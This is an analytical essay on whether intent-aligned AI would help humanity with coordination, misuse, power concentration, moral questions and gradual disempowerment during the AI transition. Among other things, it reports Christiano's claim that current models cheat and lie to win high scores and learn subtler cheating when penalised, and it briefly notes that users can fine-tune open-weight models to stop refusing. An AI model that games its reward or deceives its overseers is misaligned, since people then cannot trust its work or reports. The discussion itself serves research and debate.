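# Whether intent-aligned AI would help humanity solve the remaining problems of the AI transition

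## What intent alignment is and what it leaves unsolved

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. AI safety researchers have spent much of the past decade looking for ways to build such systems, because a very capable system without this property might pursue other aims at humanity's expense. Even if they succeed, states and companies could race each other, criminals could use obedient systems, governments could respond too late, and the question of what a good future looks like would remain open. Many researchers hope that aligned systems would help with these problems. How sound that hope is affects what people should work on during the AI transition, the period in which AI goes from a limited tool to a system able to do most intellectual work.

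### Christiano's definition

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who was an alignment researcher at OpenAI when he proposed it in April 2018. He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He compared A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant counts as aligned even if he is bad at the job. Christiano first called this "alignment", but by 2021 he was using the more exact name "intent alignment" in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

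A system can make many mistakes and still meet the definition. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, while H in fact prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because A was trying to do what H wants and was only mistaken about what that was. An aligned system may also misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. It would try to find out what H prefers when the question is worth the interruption, but it might misjudge when that is.

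Intent alignment allows for mistakes, and one is much more serious than the rest. An aligned system may build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one, so alignment in one generation of systems doesn't guarantee alignment in the next. This was a remote possibility in 2018, but AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), Christiano predicted that humans will soon find large parts of that work extremely hard to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to check AI.

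The definition also leaves open whether H ought to want the thing. Christiano distinguished getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right, and he meant only the former. When readers pressed him, he explained that by "want" he meant some hard-to-define idealisation, closer to what H would endorse after hearing the crucial considerations than to H's passing wish. The more idealised the "want", the fewer problems alignment leaves unsolved, and the harder alignment becomes. On the plainer reading, which is closer to what companies train for, an aligned assistant to a cruel man would help him be cruel.

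It is also unclear what it means for a system to be "trying" to do something. Christiano thought that a system may not be trying to achieve the objective its developers trained it on, just as most humans are not trying to maximise their number of descendants even though evolution optimised them for reproductive fitness. So nobody can establish that a system is aligned just by reading its training objective.

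### Motivation and competence

The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the definition, described it as splitting the whole problem into motivation and competence. Motivation means getting the system to try to do what people want, and competence means making it good enough to succeed. The older approach was to define good behaviour and then optimise for it, and a failure at either step is dangerous. Shah preferred the new split because it puts the urgent danger in the motivation part. A system that tries to do what people want but makes mistakes is much less likely to cause human extinction than one with other aims, though he allowed that one of its mistakes might be to build such a system.

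Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophy of AI, found the split useful but disliked the priorities that came with it. People need to understand their own values better, and they need protection from AI systems that others use to manipulate them. The split treats helping with either as a matter of competence, but Dai thought both were urgent. Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that realising this is easy but actually helping seems much harder. He also asked how the system would know which actions are high-impact before it knows what matters.

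Shah conceded that defending people against manipulation probably takes great competence and that there would be no time to develop it slowly, although he expected the problem to arrive later. Christiano, who conceded more, regretted writing that the problems outside his definition were much less urgent, and said it was not obvious that alignment should take priority over them. His definition marks off a problem he wanted to study separately, but it doesn't show that the others can wait.

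How much intent-aligned AI would help depends largely on the order in which it becomes competent at different tasks. A model might become excellent at programming or persuasion years before it is any good at diplomacy or moral philosophy, and perfect motivation would not close that gap.

### The remaining problems

In his interview with Filan, Christiano divided the other risks by when they arise. Some arise later, in a civilisation run largely by AI systems. He said that calling these "AI risks" is a bit like calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution, and he saw them as problems for that later civilisation to deal with. Others arise early in the transition, before AI systems are competent enough to play a significant part, "so a lot of the work falls to us". Deferral, which means leaving a problem for later in the expectation that aligned AI will help to solve it, makes sense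 for the late risks but is much more doubtful for the early ones. Five early problems recur in the debate.

Coordination is the most familiar problem that intent alignment leaves unsolved. Suppose laboratories in the United States and China both have AI systems that do as they are told, and both governments would prefer a slower pace. If each government asks its system how to avoid falling behind, each will get an excellent answer, and the race may continue. Theft makes slowing down even harder. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano argued that if a laboratory holds back a powerful model, a rival state may steal its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), which would make it hard for the laboratory to go slowly. He was thinking mainly of systems that humans cannot control, but theft would undermine a pause just as much if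 the model were obedient.

Intent alignment also leaves misuse unsolved. If a user wants to break into a hospital's computers, a model that does what its user wants will look for a way in. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, putting the company's intent above the user's. But anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can train it to stop refusing.

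Regulation would lag behind AI development even if every model were perfectly aligned. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44. At that pace, a rule that takes a year to draft, consult on and bring into force will apply to products that did not exist when drafting began.

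Better alignment can worsen the problem of who holds power. A ruler who wants to shell a city has always needed soldiers willing to fire, and soldiers sometimes refuse, but an AI workforce that reliably does what its sole controller wants would not. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he fears a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and an enfeebled public. He also supports a pause in AI development, so he isn't proposing that anyone build unaligned superintelligence. His remedy depends on that pause holding, because if superintelligence is built anyway, less alignment research looks like poor protection against tyranny. His concern is still valid even if his remedy is wrong,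 since intent alignment doesn't settle whose intent the AI follows.

Moral questions, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, are the hardest to hand over to AI. In late 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a paper in favour of designing AI systems without whatever might give them a claim to rights. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described many very negative reactions to the paper and agreed with them. An assistant can set out the arguments for its principal, but "do what the principal wants" doesn't settle a question that is partly about what the principal should want. Christiano told Filan that errors of this type scared him because the people making them would not notice. A society that reflects badly ends up satisfied with its conclusions, and there is nobody outside it to tell it to try again.

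Some people hope that intent-aligned AI would provide cheap, plentiful expert advice and labour for all five problems. For example, it could check compliance with treaties, repair insecure software, draft rules and lay out moral arguments. If they are right, alignment is the problem to solve first, and much of today's work on the others will look slow and clumsy in retrospect.

The circularity objection is that AI help would make a society more competent only where much of that competence already exists, because somebody has to ask for the help, tell good advice from bad and get others to act on it.

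Neither position is new, but the argument became livelier at the end of 2026, when researchers and commentators debated whether people who built an aligned superintelligence could avoid handing the future over to it. Mowshowitz thought that lacking a good plan for even an *aligned* superintelligence is a strong reason not to build one.

### Civilizational competence

Civilizational competence is the ability of societies, rather than individual experts, to notice serious problems, judge them correctly, agree on a response and carry it out in time. These four abilities are separate, and an episode from autumn 2026 shows that a society can be much better at some of them than at others.

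METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR was able to detect this because Anthropic gave it access. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a respectable reason, but the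 redactions leave other experts unable to check the finding.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not. METR was still measuring the faster pace in October, which suggests that the slowdown had not yet happened.

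A society that fails at any one of the four may fail altogether. AI that made governments far better at noticing danger would change little if the problem was getting them to agree. The words "in time" also make competence depend on how fast events move. In 2021, Christiano expected that changes that now take decades would eventually take years, and then perhaps months. If AI makes problems develop faster and leaves institutions as they are, civilizational competence falls.

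### What evidence from present systems can show

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, could do a good deal of expert work by the end of 2026. Christiano cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each, in which the share that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). The title of a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) says that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and are getting harder to measure. At Anthropic, however, the models still served mostly as assistants to human researchers. Forecasters differ on what comes next. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, in a conversation hosted by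 Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

These systems are not reliably intent-aligned. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. By Patel's account, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. People are therefore deferring even alignment to AI, although they were supposed to solve it first.

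All evidence from present systems is therefore indirect, and it can mislead in either direction. Suppose a minister consults a model and decides badly. The cause may be sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If sycophancy is a fault of motivation, an aligned model would not have it, and the case is only weak evidence against the hope that aligned AI would help. But the minister may have wanted reassurance, in which case an aligned model might have given it too. If the minister instead decides well, the reason may be only that the question was easy to check and no rival was using a model to confuse the matter.

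Evidence about how people and institutions behave carries over better. Whether officials read a warning and how long a ministry takes to start using a new tool depend more on the institution's habits than on the AI's motives.

We can work out in theory what would have to be true for AI help to arrive in time, but not whether it is true. History provides better evidence about outcomes, since leaders have ignored good advisers before and whole publics have gained new means of communication, although no earlier adviser was as cheap or available in such numbers. Isolating an assistant's effect on a decision requires an experiment, and experiments tend to be short, with little at stake for the participants. The stakes are real when a security team or a public agency uses a frontier model at work, but it is hard to know how the same people would have done without it, and the most capable organisations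 may well adopt first. The events of 2026 come closest to testing all four abilities together, but they are few, they involve systems that were not aligned, and much of the record comes from companies with an interest in how those events are interpreted.

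## The argument for leaving other problems to aligned AI

The case for deferral is short enough to write out in full. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, state it in order to argue against it. With its steps numbered, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many of the other problems will arise only after someone has built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert at nearly all intellectual work.
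2. If the superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and earlier work on the other problems will have been for nothing.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.
4. So alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't require estimating how likely alignment is to succeed. Optimists and pessimists about alignment can both accept its conclusion, because work on the other problems looks wasted on either view.

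However, the argument treats the odds of alignment as fixed. Suppose two companies are racing and each skips a month of safety testing to stay ahead. Getting them to agree to slow down would be work on coordination, and it would also make a misaligned superintelligence less likely. A defender could count this as alignment work, which seems fair, but "work only on alignment" would then include a good deal of diplomacy.

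In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave another reason for deferral when he explained why he left it to future AI systems to keep their own successors aligned. He argued that work on that problem today is less likely to make the difference, because someone much smarter will have had a reasonable opportunity to solve it. He aimed to leave future people, by which he meant mostly AIs, in a situation roughly as good as ours. By his account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group much more pessimistic about alignment, wanted a win to include resolving a whole list of future challenges. Christiano's standard is more modest, but people could still fail to meet it, because successors who inherit a dictatorship are worse off than we are even if they are much smarter.

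### The treaty story

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, includes a story about how aligned AI might help. Two countries are in an arms race to build artificial general intelligence. Both know the danger, but neither wants to limit the power of its systems. They build assistants that stay under their operators' control, and the assistants help the operators broker an international treaty. In the peace that follows, researchers solve the foundational safety problems and build an AI that can improve itself and is provably safe.

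In the FAQ's more pessimistic version, the countries go to war, and the side with the more powerful AI wins and sets up a world government. Humans at least stay in control. But the assistants are aligned in both versions, so whether the countries sign a treaty or go to war depends on what the two governments want and whether they trust each other, not on the assistants' alignment.

The FAQ acknowledges that the assistants are not guaranteed to prevent nuclear wars or evil dictatorships, but they would provide cheap labour for people who already want to do so. A team of 1,000 competent people could make substantial progress on preventing nuclear war in ten years, but such a team is slow and expensive to assemble, and an assistant might bring similar benefits much sooner. The FAQ also addresses the worry that the result could be a world dictatorship. It replies that this would still be better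 than extinction, and that preventing it is a separate question that calls for policy and social influence. This is a good defence of working on alignment, but it gives no reason to postpone the policy work.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, and have not lost control to AI. This differs a little from intent alignment because he leaves open what part the AI's motives play. People who solved the problem in this sense would have safe, superintelligent help with whatever came next. Carlsmith cares most about help with the transition itself, such as designing the next generation of AI safely, improving governance and coordination, and making wise decisions about hard ethical questions.

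Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment requires only that some humans could obtain these benefits, so a totalitarian regime that used its superintelligence badly would still meet it. He also says a developer might solve the problem too late, for example when another developer's rogue AI is already loose. If Carlsmith is right, solving alignment makes safe help available to some people, but the argument for deferral also depends on those people using it well and in time.

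### Two feedback loops

In the numbered argument, people wait for superintelligence, but weaker systems could start helping much earlier. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help researchers build more capable AI systems, which are then better at helping. In the safety loop, people use AI labour, where they can do so safely, to make new capabilities safe, to measure and forecast risk, and to hold back development when necessary. Progress on these lets people safely use more capable systems, which can then do more of the same work.

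The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If AI does most of the capabilities research while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans, Carlsmith expects a disaster, at least if alignment is fairly hard and developers don't hold back.

Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. One strategy is to reach this period, stay in it for as long as possible and do an enormous amount of safety work. A six-month pause then would provide six months of very capable AI labour, much more than the same pause would provide today. But these systems would be close to dangerous, and Carlsmith grants that people are right to distrust anyone who races towards that danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

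Carlsmith doesn't claim to know that the window exists. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it becomes very useful for safety, or progress might be so fast that the window lasts only weeks. One commenter on the essay pointed out that developers differ in what they can safely build, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company might stay inside the window while a rival built AI beyond it. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the model simple. These complications matter a lot for deferral, because staying in the window would require the coordination that AI is supposed to help with.

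Carlsmith also worries that AI systems may gain the skills for automating capabilities research much earlier than the skills for safety work, which would give the capabilities loop a head start. In the next essay, Carlsmith explained why some skills might lag. Developers can train an AI system to do a task well if they can tell good work from bad. That is easy when the goal is to raise a number, and manageable in experimental science, where they can check ideas against experimental results. In conceptual research, they can often only have people think about the answer, which is a much weaker check.

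Carlsmith was writing about alignment research, but the same reasoning could explain why AI might master programming years before diplomacy or moral philosophy. Engineers can test whether a software fix works, but it may take decades to learn whether a treaty was good, and no experiment will settle what a society owes to digital minds.

The same essay also proposes deferring the alignment of superintelligence. People should first build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, then use them to work out how to align it. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who call this kind of plan an ordering error because people need alignment before they can safely rely on AI to produce it. He answers that making a human-level researcher safe is probably much easier than making a superintelligence safe. Even if the automated researchers are safe, the people in charge might not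 give them enough time, computing power or staff, so he still wants developers to be able to slow down. He also worries about complacency, since a plan to leave alignment to AI can hide how much work remains for humans.

### Three groups of tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, describes particular AI tools and how each would help. It sorts them into epistemic tools, coordination tools and tools that each target a single risk. These descriptions are easier to check than the general claim that AI will help with coordination.

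Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and what they might do about it. A good forecast of a new weapon gives a government more time to prepare. If two rivals trust the same forecasting system because of its track record, they may come to expect the same things, which removes one source of conflict. AI fact-checkers would help people know which sources to trust, and AI help with philosophy might save a society from a moral error nobody had noticed.

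Coordination tools are for cases where everyone would be better off with an agreement but can't reach one. Negotiators often have too little time or too many parties to satisfy, and they hide information that would weaken their position. An AI system could compare thousands of possible deals and use each side's secrets without revealing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI delegates that negotiate, report the agreed deal and forget everything else. Experiments would need to test whether groups bargain better with AI help.

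Two states might both be willing to limit their AI training but fail to make a deal because neither can be sure that the other would comply. Forethought proposes using AI arms inspectors that could be trusted not to leak sensitive information. But both states would first have to agree that the inspector was honest, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating may well suspect the rival's software too.

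The tools aimed at a single risk include automated alignment research, better protection for model weights, and screening to stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous virus. They add a great deal of labour to fields that are short of it. Alignment work that looks impossible to finish in time might become possible with enough spending on computing power. These tools probably need the least cooperation from society, because a laboratory can secure its own computers without persuading a rival to do anything.

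Forethought warns that coordination tools could also help a small group seize and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats, or lock humanity into choices made before people are wise enough to choose well.

Forethought recommends working to speed up these AI tools instead of waiting for them. Companies will build the most profitable tools soon after they become possible, but less profitable ones might come many months or even years later than they could have. Even a small speed-up may matter if it means that virus screening, for example, arrives just before AI that can design viruses instead of just after. One organisation can speed up a tool alone by collecting training data, writing performance tests or making the tool easier to use, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require a consensus. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of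 people who work on existential risk should focus on such tools now.

### When deferral fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can be left to future AI. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today will make little difference once that AI arrives. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to build expertise in these areas.

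Leaving a problem to aligned AI fails most clearly when the problem arrives before AI that could help solve it. Someone could use AI well short of superintelligence to try to take over a country. If they succeeded, they would control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI itself taking over, because AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping powerful humans. Sometimes the best response to an early problem is to delay it. The two also suggest a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people can think about space with help from better AI.

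Some problems require preparation long before they arrive. The norms diplomats are setting now for autonomous weapons may affect how many drones states build later. The last significant agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new ones by around 2027. Time lags also make early action necessary. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn about a subject before they can judge advice on it. A president or chief executive who takes office before superintelligence arrives may still be in office when it does, and leaders often choose advisers for their loyalty.

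A bargain may also be possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The expected share is the same, so the preference depends on the country valuing the first fifth more than each later fifth.

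To illustrate how strong the effect could be, suppose a country values a share at its square root, so that having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The country would therefore trade that chance for any guaranteed share above 4%. Once the race is over, though, the winner can keep everything and has no selfish reason to sign.

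The bargain can fail even before that if both sides are too confident. With the same formula, a country that thinks it has a 70% chance of winning will want at least 49% (0.7 squared). If both countries think so, their demands add up to 98%, and a deal is just possible. If both put their chances at 75%, each will want about 56%, and no division satisfies them both. A forecasting tool that both sides trusted could correct this overconfidence. But if it predicted the winner with near certainty, the likely loser would have almost nothing to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging. They hope AI could help, but that help would also have to come before the winner was known.

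### A timing calculation

All these tests are partly about dates. AI help is in time only if

**arrival date + adoption lag + decision time < date of the problem**

where the adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and an institution making decisions with it. Suppose that an AI system able to design a good inspection scheme for AI training will arrive in 12 months. A foreign ministry needs another 12 months to approve and learn to use it, and then 6 months to negotiate the agreement. The problem, a race that nobody can stop any more, arrives in 24 months. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time is instructive.

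| Case | Arrival (months) | Adoption lag | Decision time | Help takes effect | Problem arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 12 | 6 | month 30 | month 24 | 6 months late |
| Tool arrives 3 months earlier | 9 | 12 | 6 | month 27 | month 24 | 3 months late |
| Adoption lag cut to 4 months | 12 | 4 | 6 | month 22 | month 24 | 2 months early |
| AI progress twice as fast | 6 | 12 | 6 | month 24 | month 12 | 12 months late |

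Faster AI progress makes the last case worse, even though the tool arrives sooner. The gap between the tool and the problem shrinks from 12 months to 6, while the ministry still needs 18 months. So anyone who hopes that faster progress will bring help in time has to explain why institutions would speed up too.

Some of them might, since AI could draft papers and train staff. But procedures can be rigid even in an emergency, and better advice from AI would not shorten a notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American drug regulator, which in 2020 held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. They suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

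Adoption lag also leaves an institution with old models. If capability doubles every four months, a twelve-month lag puts the institution three doublings behind, or a factor of eight. When the newest model can do tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours, the institution's model can only do tasks that take two hours.

The four-month figure is based on METR's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, but every 196 days over the whole series back to GPT-2. At the slower rate, a year's lag amounts to about 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.6.

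Even the range between these two rates is uncertain. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) said that its expanded set of tasks was already nearly saturated, so it needed longer tasks to measure stronger models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, says that some measurements come late and that METR skips some models. The tasks are also mostly software work, so a model that gets eight times better by this measure may not become eight times better at drafting a treaty.

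How much the lag matters also depends on what the institution is doing. A health ministry that uses a year-old model to plan a vaccination campaign may get a plan almost as good as the newest model would produce. But a tax office that uses the same year-old model to defend its computers is much worse off if the attacker has the newest one.

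## The objection that using AI advice already takes competence

The foreign ministry in the timing calculation is slow but otherwise sensible. Its officials ask for an inspection scheme, recognise a good one and start negotiating. Critics doubt that real governments would manage even this, and their circularity objection is a dilemma. A society that can already seek, recognise and act on good advice could handle much of the AI transition with its current human experts, while one that can't will waste whatever its AI systems tell it. In both cases, aligned AI makes less difference than proponents of deferral assume.

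The dilemma is too strong in this form. A small country might have honest, careful officials but only a dozen people who understand frontier AI. Its government could follow good advice that nobody in the country could have produced, so cheap expertise would help it a lot. Some help also works in badly governed countries. The last natural outbreak of smallpox ended in Somalia in 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia, because health workers could trace and vaccinate people without needing much from the Somali state.

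The objection makes more sense as a claim about degree. Some kinds of help are useless until a society is fairly competent, and help with the AI transition may be one of them.

### What has to happen for advice to help

For advice to change anything, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone with the power to act asks for it.
2. The answer is sound.
3. The person who asked recognises that it is sound.
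4. That person acts on it.
5. The other people whose cooperation matters go along.

Intent alignment helps most by making the advice sounder. An aligned system doesn't slant its advice to serve its own purposes, although it may still be wrong if it is bad at the subject. Alignment can also make good advice easier to recognise, but only for people with good reason to believe the system is aligned. They can stop looking for hidden motives and just check the reasoning. This may not help much. If two ministers bring opposite recommendations to a meeting, each from an assistant that serves its own minister faithfully, the head of government still has to choose between them.

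The rest depends mostly on people. An aligned assistant might raise a danger unprompted if it thinks its principal would want to know. But if he has made it clear that he doesn't want to hear about the danger, the assistant may well not mention it. Having an aligned assistant also won't give him the courage to act, and his opponents may have aligned assistants that help them oppose him.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then about 17%. If the AI's answers were always sound, that chance would rise only to 24%, whereas raising every step to 90% would bring it to 59%. If a leader asks only one time in twenty, the chance cannot exceed 5%, however reliable the later steps are.

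MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar problem in fact-checking. Scientific evidence isn't hard to find, but people often keep their political views after a correction, and few use or trust fact-checking organisations. The notes that users of X add to misleading posts seem to work better, largely because they appear quickly and give context instead of just a warning. So good design can help people recognise a sound answer, even when the answer is no better.

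Whether anyone asks AI for advice depends on who is in office. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one leader might use superintelligence to cooperate widely and another to advance a narrow interest or a harmful ideology. AI could also make it easier for leaders to pick advisers for their loyalty. A president who dismisses an honest adviser has to find a new one and perhaps explain the change to the press, while switching to a more agreeable model might take an afternoon.

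The two authors are more hopeful about the models themselves. They assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable AI, so companies will supply it. That seems right for a navigation app, because drivers soon notice its mistakes. The assumption seems weaker for advice about a ten-year policy, because a leader who gets flattering advice may have retired before anyone finds out it was wrong.

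### Gradual disempowerment

The dilemma treats a society as one person deciding whether to listen to advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what keeps the economy, culture and the state working for people. It argues that steady improvements in AI could end human influence over all three, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

People influence institutions partly through explicit choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. A government that depends on income tax needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI does the work and the government depends on taxes from AI companies instead, it needs those citizens much less. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to use the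 formal powers they still have.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Every system in the example may be doing just what its principal wants. The tax office's system collects taxes, the company's makes money, and the lobbyist's persuades legislators, but none of the principals has the job of keeping ordinary people powerful.

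In the online discussion of the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was sceptical that this could happen if developers solved alignment at little extra cost. He expected people to train AI systems to give advice and to ask them where different ways of running a government or company would lead. If the AI systems predicted that humans would lose all their power, people would do something else. Shareholders, board members and politicians would ask out of self-interest, because they want to keep what they have. Greenblatt accepted that an organisation might delude many people, but he did not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before the organisations they ran had deluded them.

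Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, asked who the "we" seeking advice would be. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers are much less free than Greenblatt supposed. They get money and status from an institution and serve it in return, often without noticing. He then imagined how a wise, law-abiding AI adviser would answer. It confirms that the user is on the way to disempowerment and that avoiding this would take a massive reform of government. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching it, so it offers some mental health advice instead.

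The joke is unfair to ordinary reform. In a democracy, people can legally found a party, lobby a legislature or draft a constitutional amendment, and a law-abiding assistant could help with any of these. But Kulveit has a point about countries where the government has outlawed serious opposition. His point would also apply in a democracy if the people who write the assistant's rules stand to lose from the reform.

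The two sides are closer than they sound. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, credits Greenblatt and others with the point that AI agents aligned to a person or organisation will at some stage naturally start working on the problem. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, grants that it would help at the margin if everyone had a personal AI representative. He doubts this would be enough, because states and corporations also pursue goals and would have AI systems aligned to them. Representatives would also differ in ability, depending on how much computing power their principals could pay for. Kulveit compares this to suing a very large company, which can probably get the better legal team even now.

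Greenblatt's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. If powerful people ask for advice and act on it, then *some* humans stay in power. He said he was worried that AI might help a few people gain far more power than everyone else. A timely warning that saves a ruling group would leave the distribution of power as much of a problem as before.

### Whether an adviser can supply wisdom

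Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued both sides in the same discussion and said he wasn't sure what he thought. On the optimistic side, he reasoned that people don't want bad things to happen, so if an AI system tells them that something bad is coming, they will ask what they can do about it, and it will tell them. On the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom out of nothing.

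One of Byrnes's examples was Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. They would have told him the controls would harm the country. Chávez didn't ask, or didn't listen, or wasn't trying to do what was best for Venezuela. Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different outcome if the economists had been AI systems.

Another example was the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American rules stopped many laboratories from testing people for the virus. Byrnes thought that no official would have asked an AI assistant directly whether to ban testing, which might have prompted it to object. Junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones would have asked how to avoid a decision that might backfire on them. A faithful assistant could have answered both questions well without anyone mentioning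 the ban.

Developers could avoid this problem by building AI systems that give more weight to what people would want on reflection than to what they want now. This is close to the idealised "want" Christiano had in mind. Byrnes's pessimistic side pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers. Unwise users might also refuse such a system, just as religious fundamentalists would avoid one with a reputation for changing believers' minds. An AI system designed to make its principals wiser also steers them to some extent, so its designers would need to get it right the first time.

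One commenter suggested that it might not matter if some people ignored good advice, because they would lose influence to people who took it, and this would be a one-time loss. Even if only 1% of people listened properly, humans would still have some control over the future. Another commenter answered that this doesn't work for problems where nearly everyone has to take part. Someone investing their own savings can benefit from good advice whatever their neighbours do. But if half of the relevant decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to stop a race, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

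### Slow problems and the climate

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a more general reason for optimism in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly, so people would understand it much better than they do now and could respond with the help of powerful AI. An AI takeover or AI-assisted coup, by contrast, may not be obvious until it is too late to respond. He concludes that work on gradual disempowerment can probably wait.

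Climate change is a good test of Davidson's argument, though he wasn't writing about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention two years later. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. The advice was sound and most governments said they accepted it, but progress stalled when it came to acting on it and getting others to act, because the costs came early, the benefits were spread across the world, and fossil fuel producers fought back.

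Climate policy has had some success. Emissions have fallen in many rich countries, and projections of warming this century are lower than they were before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Much of this progress came from cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which made it less costly for governments to do what scientists had long recommended. If that is a guide, AI may do more good by making the right action cheaper than by explaining again why it is right. For example, a cheap way to verify limits on AI training might achieve more than further well-argued reports in favour of them.

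Waiting is riskier with disempowerment than with climate change. Climate change has not taken away anybody's vote, so people can still respond late, though at greater expense. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe gradually removes people's means of responding. Workers can't strike because they no longer have jobs, and voters face a state that no longer needs their taxes. By the time people understand the problem well, they might be able to do little about it.

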